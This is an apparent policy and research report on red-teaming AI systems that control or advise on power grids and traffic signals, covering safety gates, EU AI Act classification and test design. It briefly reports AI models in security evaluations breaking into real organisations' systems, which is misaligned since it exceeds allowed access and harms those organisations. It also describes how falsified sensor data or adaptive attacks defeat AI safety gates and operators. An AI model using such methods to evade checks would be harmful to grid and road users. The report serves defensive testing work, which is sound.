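A larger trial would catch more errors because it changes the voltage more, making the change easier to tell apart from meter noise. But the trial itself could push the feeder over its limit.

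The last row of the table supports making the gate mandatory. A proposer that never checks caused 72 violations when it could skip the gate and none when it couldn't, although it then released no power at all. Utilities can't know in advance whether a future or compromised model will check its commands. The requirement reduced safe release by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, neither clearly different from zero, which is small compared with the protection it offers. However, requiring the gate doesn't make it more accurate.

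### What independence has to cover

Xia's single-author preprint covers one simulated feeder and one kind of decision, whether to release solar power that might raise the voltage too far. The simulation uses snapshots rather than a continuous day, all the language models come from one company, and reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes in practice. The 95% and 3.1% figures shouldn't be applied to line switching, let alone to pumps or traffic signals. The reason the two figures differ is more general and has some support from another field.

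Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, studied agents that carry out software operations, such as changing a database. Two checks had to agree before an action went ahead. When the same model checked the same data source twice, 74.2% of unsafe proposals got through. Using a different model for the second check reduced this to 62.9%. Using the same model with an independent data source reduced it to 33.3%, and changing both reduced it to 22.9%. These figures suggest that a utility that can fund only one improvement would benefit more from a second data source than from a second vendor's model.

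The benefit depends on whether the checker can interpret the data. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions about financial tables, which their small models answered poorly, the independent source gave no advantage.

They also found that better evidence can't protect against changes made after the last check. In 36 runs they changed the database between that check and the action, and every gate that relied only on earlier readings let through the same 12 unsafe actions. A check built into the database's own write operation let through none in 216 runs. Power grids have no real equivalent, because nobody can stop demand and sunshine from changing while a command goes out. A gate can at least account for each release it has approved before judging the next, which would prevent the earlier failure in which two agents used the same spare voltage.

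These results give mixed support to the view that independent protection is enough. Safety engineers have long wanted control and safety systems kept separate. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, lists the reduction of common-cause failures among the reasons for doing so. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, also wants ordinary control systems kept independent of the safety system when their failure could place more demands on it. Xia's new gate follows that principle and stops most attacks that defeat the ordinary gate.

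The ordinary gate was already independent in the sense a vendor might advertise, because it was a separate program that used physics rather than the agent's arguments. Xia designed the new gate around independent evidence, but it still relied on one number from the solar farms, and only an adaptive attack exposed the consequences.

A simple relay with its own voltage sensor avoids this problem because it measures the voltage instead of predicting it. But it acts only after the voltage has risen, and it does so by disconnecting equipment. A gate that acts before the voltage rises has to predict it, so the gate's provider should list the source of every number in the safety calculation, including the twin's records and settings. Testers should attack each source that an outsider could reach.

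## Whether systems that only advise operators need the same testing

Most AI in utility and traffic networks advises people, and sometimes an operator is the only check between the advice and the equipment. An attacker who corrupts the advice still has to get someone to act on it. The European Commission's draft guidelines rely heavily on this obstacle and leave most advisory tools outside the AI Act's high-risk class, so the Act doesn't require providers to test them against attack. There is too little evidence on how well operators catch bad advice to justify such a broad exemption, or to justify testing every forecasting tool as strictly as a controller.

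### Why the Commission leaves most advice out

In one example in the draft, an AI system detects anomalies in a power grid and warns the control centre of an impending outage, which operators can then prevent by switching loads. The European Commission puts this system outside the high-risk class because it has no direct safety function, is one of several safety measures, and only gives operators more options. The Commission adds that even if the warning is wrong, "no outage is created".

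The case for testing advisory systems less than controllers is largely sound. A corrupted controller can issue a bad order every minute, but an operator who gets bad advice can check other screens, phone a substation or wait before acting. A utility also shouldn't assign scarce testers to tools that could hardly hurt anyone.

The claim that false warnings are harmless is weaker. A false warning is harmless only if nobody acts on it, and utilities buy these systems so that operators will act on their warnings. Suppose two lines can each carry 100 units, and line A carries 60 while line B carries 85. An attacker makes the AI warn falsely that line A is about to fail. The operator responds by moving 20 units from line A to line B, which overloads line B at 105 units.

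The Commission's explanation also leaves out missed warnings. An attacker who suppresses a warning does little harm if operators would have spotted the problem anyway, but operators who have come to rely on the tool and check the raw readings less often may miss it.

In another example, the European Commission excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, for instance at 15-minute intervals, made under a human worker's supervision. It accepts that a malfunction could mislead people inside and outside the company, affect grid stability and cause supply problems, but it sees no direct link between the system and the harm. The classification therefore depends heavily on what "direct" means.

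### Whether one principle explains the examples

The draft contains several pairs of similar systems that fall on opposite sides of the line.

| AI system | What it does | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light control | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes |
| Traffic analysis | Provides insights but doesn't trigger changes | No |
| Grid anomaly detection for critical functions | Supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
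| Grid anomaly detection with an operator's check | Flags anomalies, for example as a basis for later improvements | No |
| Outage warning | Warns the control centre, which may switch loads | No |
| Bridge monitoring | Recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Yes |
| Sewage forecast | Predicts overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Patrol robots in heating plants | Detect problems but can't intervene | No |

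An AI system can be high-risk even if it only provides information, as the sewage forecast and the first anomaly detector do. The simplest principle, that a system is high-risk if it acts on the network itself, therefore explains only the two traffic systems and the robots.

A second possibility is that a system is outside the class if a person makes the decision. That conflicts with the European Commission's rule that adding a human approver doesn't change a system's classification. Yet the Commission gives the operator's check as one of its reasons for excluding the second anomaly detector.

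The third possible criterion is whether the network can run without the AI. The Commission uses this to exclude traffic analysis and a system that predicts road maintenance. But it also says that bridges can be managed without the bridge monitor, and treats this as a sign that the monitor is a safety component, "comparable to an emergency button". Recital 55 of the AI Act supports the bridge example.

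The principle that fits best is how quickly and directly harm follows when the AI fails. A missed lorry on a weak bridge could cause a collapse within minutes, while an error in a study of past anomalies would take months to matter. This also explains the two anomaly detectors, if the second one is only for later analysis. (The draft's wording is loose enough to include live use.)

The outage warning doesn't fit even this principle, because an impending outage is urgent. Software that detects a threat to grid stability and alerts an operator matches both the outage warning and the first anomaly detector. A provider that describes it as support for decisions on grid stability could therefore take on the full high-risk duties, while a competitor that describes the same software as one precaution among several could have none.

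The borderline matters more because a later exemption is unlikely. The law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks to be of little use for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a network does more than that (*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026).

The draft applies a different test to consumer products. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component whatever its stated purpose, because its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning, an explosion or a fire. Under the infrastructure chapter, a system must instead perform one of six protective functions. An optimiser for a household boiler could therefore be a safety component while an optimiser for a city's gas network is not. The final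 guidelines may have to remove this difference, because the newer Article 6(1b) is also based on the consequences of failure.

The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage "caused by third parties", which is puzzling. If third parties include attackers, a tool built only to protect a network from sabotage would be outside the class, yet the draft includes cameras that protect electricity sites, presumably from intruders. The exclusion mentions intermediation services, so the Commission may have been thinking of online marketplaces. The final version should make this clear.

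### How adding a backup can remove the duty to test

Under the draft, anyone classifying an AI system should consider whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. This is partly why the draft excludes the gas-pipeline maintenance predictor.

Under this rule, adding a safeguard could remove the legal requirement for the tests most likely to reveal that the safeguard doesn't work. Suppose the AI check on solar releases is high-risk, and the utility adds a relay that disconnects the solar farm when the voltage gets too high. The provider can now argue that the check no longer needs the Act's tests for resistance to attack, because the relay would prevent the harm. The Act doesn't require tests of the relay either, because it isn't an AI system. But if the relay takes its reading from the same sensor as the check, an attacker who falsifies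 that reading defeats both.

Providers also have to classify their products before selling them, when they may not know what backup each customer has. A provider could require a backup in its instructions, but its exemption would then depend on equipment it has never seen.

The best reply is that legal duties should depend on the danger, and a real backup reduces the danger. The independent pressure trip at the gas station limited harm no matter what the AI did, and testing the AI could not have guaranteed that. If companies install such trips to avoid paperwork, the public is safer. The exemption isn't automatic, because the backup must be able to prevent the harm. A relay that relies on the same falsified sensor as the AI can't do that, so a careful reading of the draft would already disqualify it.

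This reply is convincing for accidental failures. For attacks, it holds only if the backup still works after an attacker has corrupted the AI's data, which someone has to test. A reasonable compromise would let a provider rely on a backup only after testers had attacked the AI and the backup together. This would take much less work than full testing, because they would only need to find out whether one attacker could defeat both. The draft doesn't include such a test.

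### How well people catch bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it among people using older, non-AI automation in aviation and task monitoring: they overlooked problems that the system failed to flag, and they followed its incorrect advice. On a power grid, a suppressed outage warning could lead to the first error, and a false warning could lead to the second.

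The report also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Labelling data is very different from running a grid, and the participants weren't control-room operators. Still, the effect of effort is a concern for control rooms, where an operator might accept a recommendation with one click but need ten minutes to check it.

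Results are more encouraging for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three others that did the same found only much weaker evidence of bias. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so its counts are approximate.)

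This is probably the best evidence for the Commission's view. Grid operators are trained, know their network, and are accountable for the result. But experts catch errors by noticing a conflict with something else they know, and a capable attacker will choose an error that creates no such conflict. Experience may therefore not help operators much against the feeder's false voltage reading.

Studies in control rooms are harder to find. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviews one, a 2025 experiment by Abbas and colleagues on AI decision support and operators' mental and physical states. Other papers it reviews cover radiology, simulated medical cases and drone supervision. None of these sources gives an error rate for grid or traffic operators who receive advice corrupted by an attacker. A utility would need that figure before relying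 on its staff as the safeguard.

The shortage is partly because these tools are so new. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision aids in a transmission control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving congested lines, and the operators decide which one to use. Congestion can cause cascading failures and a large blackout, so bad advice could have serious consequences. Under the Commission's draft, though, GridOptions would probably count as decision support and fall outside the high-risk class.

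Offering several plans should encourage operators to compare them instead of just approving one, but it gives no protection if all the plans start from the same false data. Suppose three plans appear to load a line to 90, 94 and 97 units, against a limit of 100. If an attacker has made the line look 12 units less loaded than it is, the real loads would be 102, 106 and 109, so the line would be overloaded whichever plan the operator chose.

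### What Article 14 does about over-reliance

Article 14 of the AI Act aims to keep overseers aware of automation bias, but an operator can't learn the true voltage from awareness alone. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls the provision a vague recognition of human fallibility.

Some interfaces go further than a warning and try to make operators think before they accept the AI's advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes such interfaces and notes that people can rely too much on AI even when they keep formal authority. For example, the screen could ask the operator to estimate the voltage after a release before it shows the AI's prediction. That might catch careless approvals, but the operator's estimate would still start from the falsified reading.

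A larger gap is that Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The Commission leaves many advisory tools out of that class, partly because an operator makes the decision. These tools are therefore not covered by Article 14, the only provision that deals with operators who trust AI too much, even though the operator may be their main safeguard.

### What industry and other groups want

In the consultation on the draft guidelines, which closed on 23 July 2026, the software industry group BSA asked the Commission to exclude any AI system if a human reviews its output and it can't directly control what it analyses (*Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines*, 2026). BSA was commenting on the draft's chapter about products, but the definition of a safety component is the same for infrastructure. BSA also wants the Commission to count only real risks, not theoretical ones.

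BSA's rule would be much clearer than the current examples. It would probably also remove the first grid anomaly detector and the sewage forecast from the high-risk class, and it treats human review as effective without requiring evidence. BSA's members sell AI software, so they would benefit from a narrower class.

In an earlier consultation, Eurelectric (2025), which represents the European electricity industry, similarly wanted to limit the high-risk class to AI that directly affects safety components and to exclude supportive tools. It warned that companies without the resources to meet the documentation duties might have to shut down useful algorithms. This concern is serious, because a utility that switches off a good anomaly detector to avoid paperwork may be less safe. The German energy and water association (BDEW) fears that a disproportionate number of uses in the energy industry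 could count as high-risk, as it wrote in *Stellungnahme Durchführungsgesetz KI Verordnung*, its comments on Germany's law to implement the AI Act.

*The AI Act in the electricity sector*, from the Florence School of Regulation, reports that stakeholders and researchers often call the definition of a safety component too narrow. Its example is AI that manages customers' electricity demand, which could escape the high-risk duties. The school also notes that the Act has no liability rules, so if a faulty AI system damages the grid itself, the grid's owner may have to rely on national law, which differs between countries. The assurance company DNV warned in May of operational risks if energy networks adopt AI without clear governance, according to OE Digital's *DNV Calls for Stronger AI Assurance in Energy Grids* (2026). DNV sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest.

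Both sides agree that the rules need to be clearer. The digital-rights group CDT Europe told the Commission that several examples in the draft could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. Eurelectric's *Current intelligence* says system operators lack guidance on which AI applications are high-risk. In a separate consultation on AI in energy, ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, asked for guidance on real-time operations, a common classification of safety risks, and certification methods. A classification with several levels could require some testing of advisory tools without imposing all the duties of a high-risk system. The Florence School expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

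### How much testing advice needs

The amount of testing an advisory system gets should depend on what operators can do with its advice, how soon they can do it, and whether they have other evidence to check it against. A tool that suggests next month's maintenance may need little more than accuracy tests and a few basic attacks. A tool that advises operators to switch loads within minutes needs testing against much the same attacks on its data and model as an automatic controller.

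The main difference is what counts as a successful attack. Testers count unsafe commands when the AI controls equipment directly, but when it only advises, they count the unsafe recommendations that operators accept, so they need real operators in the test.

Suppose 20 operators each handle 12 recommendations on a simulator, 3 of which the testers have corrupted. If operators accept 6 of the 60 corrupted recommendations, the unsafe-approval rate is 10%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 5% to 20% if all 60 decisions are treated as independent. The actual interval is somewhat wider because decisions by the same operator aren't independent.

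The testers also have to count how much good advice the operators reject, since someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the corrupted recommendations. If a quarter of the advice is bad, operators will soon become suspicious. In a real control room they might see thousands of good recommendations before the first bad one, so the true acceptance rate for bad advice could be well above 10%. Testers can reduce this problem by spreading a few attacks over many ordinary training sessions.

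In half of the sessions, the screen could also show a reading from a meter that the attacker can't alter. If operators accept far fewer unsafe recommendations in those sessions, the utility has good reason to install the meter. If they don't, it should add an automatic gate that uses its own measurements to block unsafe actions the operators approve.

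## Whether results from simulators hold for live networks

Nearly every attack described so far ran on a simulator or on recorded data. A utility needs to know how far such results apply to its own pumps, relays and staff. The few studies that ran the same attack in simulation and on real equipment mostly found the same physical effect with different timing. But they used very small networks, and they attacked communications and controllers rather than AI models.

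### Why testers rarely attack a live network

If an attack on a live feeder succeeds, customers get unsafe voltage. Testers learn little even from harmless attempts, because they cannot return a live network to the same starting state thousands of times. They would also have to wait for dangerous conditions, such as a bright day with low demand, and then make them worse.

They therefore use substitutes, which differ in how much of the system is real.

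| Test environment | What it reproduces | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The physics, in simplified form, and often the AI and its checks | Device delays, messy data, staff |
| Digital twin | One particular network's layout and records, sometimes with live data | Anything the records get wrong |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real controllers connected to a simulated process | Equipment damage, effects beyond the simulated part |
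| Physical testbed | Real equipment and a small real process | The size and variety of a full network |
| Shadow running | The live network's data at full scale | The results of following the AI's orders |

### Software simulations and digital twins

A simulation can show the true state of the grid alongside the state the operator sees. *Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) logs the voltages in both states for a 14-bus grid over a simulated day. Demand follows a smooth curve, and the software calculates a steady state at each step, so it leaves out brief disturbances between steps.

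The choice of model can change the result. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) checked two grid models against a real incident at Sweden's Oskarshamn 3 nuclear reactor, which it imitated with an 8% rise in demand. Frequency fell below the 49.5 Hz stability threshold in both models, but only one then recovered much as the Swedish grid had. A tester who used the other model would probably have overstated the damage. The better model has only nine buses, and matching one incident doesn't show that it would accurately simulate a different kind of attack.

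Researchers use the term "digital twin" loosely. *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility* (Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) finds that most digital twins of energy systems run only in software, with little connection to physical equipment.

The US Department of Energy runs two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. One, Mjölnir, lets utilities and vendors upload an AI model and attack it (*CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). The tests estimate how likely the model is to behave unsafely, leak data or keep working when something fails. The department announced the other, Stormbreaker, in July. It tests language models and agents in power systems and operational technology (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

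Stormbreaker lets testers change one component, such as the agent's tools or instructions, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails. The announcement gives no test results and doesn't say whether real controllers are connected, so it is unclear how well Stormbreaker's results transfer to a live network.

The European Union co-funds three testing facilities for energy AI, called EnerTEF, AI-EFFECT and EnergyGuard, according to Futurium's *Energy AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. EnergyGuard has digital twins of electricity networks, hydrogen systems and buildings. Developers try their AI in a sandbox, then in a second environment that scores its trustworthiness. AI-EFFECT brings together 19 organisations, according to Fraunhofer FIT's *Advancing AI Integration in the European Energy Sector*. One of its four sites works with the grid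 operator Enel, according to Enlit's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe’s energy transition*.

EnerTEF synchronises its digital twins with physical equipment and can include real hardware in a test. Sarmas and colleagues demonstrate it on hydropower forecasting, coordinating a distribution grid, and energy use in buildings. These demonstrations show that the facility can be used to develop and run AI models, but not how well it would test their resistance to attack.

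For road traffic, *DOLL Living Lab* describes a physical site with intelligent traffic systems and a digital twin. The site belongs to CitCom.ai, an EU testing facility for smart cities.

### Real controllers and small physical networks

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a hardware-in-the-loop test with four commercial controllers connected to simulated tanks and heating processes. Language-model agents played the attacker, starting with network access to a controller and a harmful goal.

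Before counting any attacks, the team checked that:

- the controller and the simulated process responded to each other
- the process stayed safe for an hour when nobody interfered
- a prepared attack, using full knowledge of the set-up, could reach the harmful goal

A red team for an AI safety component could use the same checks. Unless testers confirm that the process runs normally without an attack, they may blame an attacker for a failure that would have happened anyway. NRT-Bench's abstract plant did not rule this out. It also helps to confirm that the attacker's goal is achievable, because an impossible goal can make a weak system look robust.

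Real controllers run in real time, which limits the number of tests. The 240 attacks took 118 controller-hours, or about half an hour each. At that rate, the 3,000 runs without a failure needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take one controller about two months.

A physical testbed also replaces the simulated process with a real one. A laboratory in Aachen, Germany, has a low-voltage grid about the size of a residential street, with heaters as loads, solar and battery inverters, and a control centre. Researchers can use it to observe how real inverters respond to a lost command, but not how a disturbance would spread through a city.

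### Shadow running

In shadow running, the AI receives a copy of the live data but its orders go only to a log. The utility has to run this test itself or give the testers a live feed. Testers can falsify the copied readings without changing what the operators see, so they can try an attack on data that has the noise and gaps of a full-sized network.

The weakness is that the AI's orders have no effect. Suppose the feeder voltage is 1.030 and the AI orders a release that would add 0.012. The release doesn't happen, so a minute later the voltage is still 1.030 and the AI gives the same order. Each order looks safe because it would raise the voltage only to 1.042, but together they would have raised it to 1.054, above the limit of 1.05. If the first release had been real, however, the AI would have seen a higher voltage and might not have given the second order. We therefore can't tell from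 the log whether the AI would have pushed the voltage over the limit.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in research on agents that run computer and communication networks. Evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose problems, but much less complete for agents that make changes themselves. Likewise, a successful shadow run is better evidence for using the AI as an adviser than for giving it control.

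### What changed between simulation and hardware

*Simulation of Multi-Stage Attack and Defense Mechanisms in Smart Grids* (2024) compared the Aachen laboratory network with a software simulation of it, both in normal operation and under three attacks on communications. In the laboratory, the attacks sometimes pushed the power drawn through the substation above 40 kW, compared with normal peaks below 30 kW. The simulation gave much the same results, with small differences that the paper attributes to delays in physical devices. The team had first measured the laboratory network's speed and delays and set the simulation to match, so a simulation based on textbook values might agree less well.

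*AI-based Attacker Models for Enhancing Multi-Stage Cyberattack Simulations in Smart Grids* (Sen, Pohl and colleagues, 2024), another study from Aachen, compares an attack in the laboratory with the same attack in simulation. When the attack cut the connection to the field devices, control-protocol messages fell by 45% in the laboratory and 48% in simulation, and the same power imbalance followed in both. The timing differed because people had to start parts of the laboratory by hand.

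The laboratory network also carried traffic that the simulation lacked. In normal operation, more than half of its packets came from remote logins that started the equipment. These logins partly hid the attacker's own, so an AI attack detector might score better on the simulated traffic. However, Sen and colleagues note that working field devices wouldn't produce these extra logins either.

Zhou and colleagues found a larger difference when their agents attacked a software controller and the four real ones.

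| Result | Software controller | Real controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted | 60 | 240 |
| Changed a value that controls the process | 60 (100%) | 137 (57%) |
| Caused lasting harm to the simulated process | 30 (50%) | 75 (31%) |
| Harm as a share of attacks that changed such a value | 50% | 55% |

Almost the whole difference arose before the attacker affected the process. After that, attacks succeeded about equally often on the software and real controllers. The software controller used one common communication method, whereas the real controllers used four. The agents read data in 118 of 120 attempts on two of the real controllers, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. The unfamiliar interfaces therefore probably mattered more than the hardware. Zhou and colleagues warn that such obstacles only slow attackers down, so a utility shouldn't rely on them.

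Learned controllers may transfer less well than attacks do. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) moved controllers from fast simulators to more detailed ones, for a traffic corridor and a group of small energy sources managed together. A simple feedback rule lost 4.3% of its performance and a conventional optimiser lost 6.9%. Every controller that relied on training or prompting lost more, except the paper's own. This is probably because a simple rule works from the current measurement, while a learned controller may depend on quirks of the simulator. The comparison was only between simulators, so the loss on a real network could be larger.

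Outside utilities, *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) found that an agent trained in simulation transferred poorly to a physical test platform. Delay is a common cause of poor transfer. Most simulators assume that an action takes effect instantly, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), but mechanical parts take time to respond.

This evidence suggests that a calibrated simulator predicts reasonably well how a lost command affects a small grid. It predicts a learned controller's reactions less reliably, so testers should repeat attacks on such a controller with the real devices and delays in place.

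### What small test grids hide

Researchers have usually tested grid agents on networks of at most a few hundred buses. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) built a typical agent from published designs and tested it on grids of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 buses. They gave it six planning tasks of increasing difficulty and ran each task ten times with each of two language models.

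The agent solved only the two easiest tasks, and only on the two smaller grids.

| Task | Model | 100 buses | 1,000 buses | 10,000 and 100,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find where a new load can connect | GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | No result |
| Find where a new load can connect | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | No result |
| Check whether new generators can support voltage | Both | 10 of 10 each | 10 of 10 each | No result |

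On the larger grids, the surrounding software failed rather than the language models. The software copied the whole network for every option it tested, so the work grew roughly with the square of the number of buses. Going from 100 buses to 100,000 would multiply the work by about a million, turning a one-second calculation into one that takes more than 11 days. The description of the network also became too long for the language model to process. Tsybina and colleagues say a newer version can handle the two easiest tasks on 10,000 buses.

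Adding buses doesn't always make a test harder. Some standard test grids are "copperplate" systems, which behave as if their lines could carry unlimited power. An earlier test of GridMind found no link between grid size and search time, and Tsybina and colleagues suspect that such grids made this result misleading. Copperplate grids are also unsuitable for red-teaming, because an attack can't overload their lines.

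In the failed DeepSeek attempts, the agent left out part of the new load, detected the omission and tried again. The software treated the corrected request as identical to the first and returned the stored results, which were wrong. A safety gate with this fault could approve a command based on results calculated before conditions changed.

The study involved no attacks. Its large grids were copies of one 100-bus block joined together, so even the 100,000-bus version lacked the irregular layout of a real network.

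### Failures that real protection would stop, and failures that simulators miss

A simulator can exaggerate danger by leaving out protection. If it omits the feeder's relay, it may record a long period at 1.06 when the real relay would have disconnected the solar farm. But protection may not prevent the harm even when it is included. In PLCBench, the controllers' protective logic was running during all 75 successful attacks. In some of the simulated processes, the harmful range began before the level that triggered protection. The researchers chose both levels, but a real plant could have the same gap.

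A simulator can also miss a failure, for example one caused by delay. Suppose a controller wants to raise the feeder from 1.028 to 1.040, so it orders an increase of 0.012. In a simulator without delays, the next reading is 1.040 and the controller stops. On the real feeder, the solar farm takes more than a minute to respond. The next reading is still 1.028, so the controller orders another 0.012, and the voltage eventually reaches

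1.028 + 0.012 + 0.012 = 1.052,

which is above the limit. An attacker who can delay readings could cause this failure without falsifying any of them.

A simulator built from the safety gate's own records can't reveal that those records are out of date, and neither could the first *TwinGridShield* experiment. Such a simulator also can't show what an operator would do during a storm with forty alarms on the screen.

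Testers are more likely to correct failures that a simulator exaggerates than failures it misses, because they tend to repeat successful attacks on better equipment and drop the rest. Suppose 10 of 200 simulated attacks succeed, and real protection stops 6 of those 10, leaving 4 confirmed failures. If 5% of the other 190 attacks would succeed on real hardware, the team has missed 9 or 10 more. Repeating a random 60 of those 190 on hardware would give the team about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

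### Keeping a test away from real networks

In 2026, AI models undergoing security evaluations broke into the systems of real organisations because the tests were misconfigured. The same mistake in an infrastructure test could let an agent send a command to a live pump or breaker. Telling the agent to stay inside the test isn't enough to prevent this, since the test may be designed to make it disobey.

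The test network should have no route to live equipment or the open internet. Zhou and colleagues used their own controllers on a separate network. A program outside the agent's sandbox checked each action the language model chose, ran it in the sandbox and returned the result, so the agent's tools didn't need internet access. A shadow run needs live data, but the connection should physically allow data to travel only from the live network to the test.

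A more faithful copy of a network is also more dangerous if isolation fails. A digital twin copied from a control room may contain the real addresses and passwords of field devices, which testers should replace before an agent sees them. They should also check the isolation from inside the test environment by trying to reach a harmless outside machine that they own, and repeat this check before every session because a small configuration change can open a route out.

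During the test, someone outside the agent's reach should watch for outgoing traffic and be able to cut the connection. Physical testbeds also need electrical or hydraulic isolation. The Aachen laboratory draws power from a medium-voltage grid through its substation, so a large enough disturbance could affect equipment outside the test even if the laboratory's computers were fully isolated.

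## A red-team test of a traffic-signal controller, step by step

Suppose a vendor has built an AI system that adjusts the traffic lights at 60 junctions in a European city. The city's road authority, a designated critical entity, wants to use it. The Commission's draft guidelines classify this use as high-risk. The city, the product, the test results and the pass marks are illustrative.

Every few seconds, the AI chooses which stream of traffic gets the next green light and for how long. It uses readings from the city's in-road detectors and vehicle position reports collected by an outside data company. Ambulances and fire engines can also send it priority requests. An ordinary signal controller in a cabinet at each junction carries out the AI's choices. If the city switches the AI off, the controllers follow a fixed-time plan.

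### State the purpose and the unsafe states

The vendor starts by stating an intended purpose that testers can check. The AI is meant to reduce waiting times and keep emergency routes clear at 60 listed junctions by choosing among signal phases already stored in each controller. It can't create new phases or change the gap between one green light and the next.

Calling the product a traffic optimiser may not free the vendor from the high-risk duties, because ambulances depend on it and ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, lists traffic management infrastructure among the high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another extension of the deadline, because the new dates don't depend on when the technical standards appear.

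The team then lists the unsafe states. For an intelligent traffic control system, the European Commission mentions gridlock, obstructed ambulances and collisions between crossing streams of traffic. Each state needs a threshold that a simulator can detect.

| Unsafe state | Illustrative threshold | Protection outside the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | Two crossing streams have a green light together, however briefly | Conflict monitor |
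| Clearance time too short | The gap between greens is below the junction's design value | Minimum gap stored in the controller |
| Blocked emergency route | An ambulance takes over 60 seconds longer than its target time to cross the area | None |
| Gridlock | A queue blocks the junction behind it for over 5 minutes | None |

A conflict monitor is separate hardware that overrides the controller and sets all the lights flashing if it detects an unsafe combination of signals, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from a US regional body. The patent *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor* lists causes of such combinations, including a malfunctioning controller, faulty switches and wiring mistakes. The monitor would respond the same way to a conflict caused by an attacker.

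The protection against short clearance times is weaker. Some monitors also check the gap between greens, but not in this example. The only protection is a setting in the same controller that receives the AI's commands, so the team marks this state as "to be tested" rather than "prevented".

Nothing outside the AI prevents the last two states, blocked routes and gridlock, so most of the attack runs should target them. A conflict monitor checks the lights but not the queues, so the AI could leave an ambulance route on red for ten minutes without triggering it.

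The monitor also creates a hazard. A junction stays in flashing mode until a technician can fix the problem, according to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base*, a US county's public information page. One flashing junction is a nuisance, but twenty in the morning peak could cause gridlock. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring* describes a monitor that also compares the signal data sent to vehicles with the lights on display, and sets the lights flashing if they disagree. Someone who corrupted that data might be able to disable a junction without tampering with its lights. The team therefore adds a fifth unsafe state: five or more junctions flashing at once.

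### Write the threat model

The main attacker wants to delay an ambulance or cause gridlock, and can alter only the vehicle reports from the data company. The team chooses this route because the reports come from outside the city, so an attacker could reach them without breaking into the control room.

The attacker has a copy of the trained model because the vendor sells the same product to other cities. During the attack, the attacker sees only what is visible from the pavement at one junction. The attacker has six weeks of specialist time and 20,000 trial runs on a simulator.

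A second, less skilled attacker sends false priority requests. The team tests this attack separately because it exploits an intended function of the AI, which is to favour vehicles that request priority.

The threat model leaves out anyone with a key to a signal cabinet or a stolen control-room login. The city covers those routes with locks and ordinary penetration tests, and the final report has to list them as untested.

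### Choose the test environments

No single environment can answer every question, so the team uses four:

- A traffic simulator, adjusted to match the city's traffic counts, runs thousands of attacks on the AI.
- A test bench connects two real controllers and their conflict monitors to simulated junctions. It shows whether the controllers refuse improper orders and whether the monitors respond.
- Shadow running on copied live data shows how often the defences raise false alarms.
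- A training console puts real operators in front of simulated attacks.

None of the attacks takes place on a street, because the city can't ask drivers and pedestrians to take part in one. Article 9 of the AI Act does allow testing in real-world conditions, and the city could use a supervised street trial to measure ordinary waiting times.

The team first runs the simulator and the bench without an attack. It also gives a trial attacker control of every input to confirm that a route can be blocked. If that attacker fails, the simulated roads are probably too empty for the test to be meaningful.

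### Set the pass marks before testing

The team sets its measures and pass marks before the test, as Article 9 requires, so the vendor cannot choose whichever measure turned out well.

| Measure | How the team calculates it | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Excess rate of unsafe states | Share of unsafe runs under attack minus share of unsafe runs without it | Upper end of the 95% interval below 3 percentage points |
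| Severity | Longest extra ambulance delay that the attack causes | Under 3 minutes |
| Time to detection | Time from the first false report to the first correct alarm, by software or staff | Median under 5 minutes |
| Recovery | Time from the end of the attack until queues match the attack-free run | Under 20 minutes in 95% of runs |
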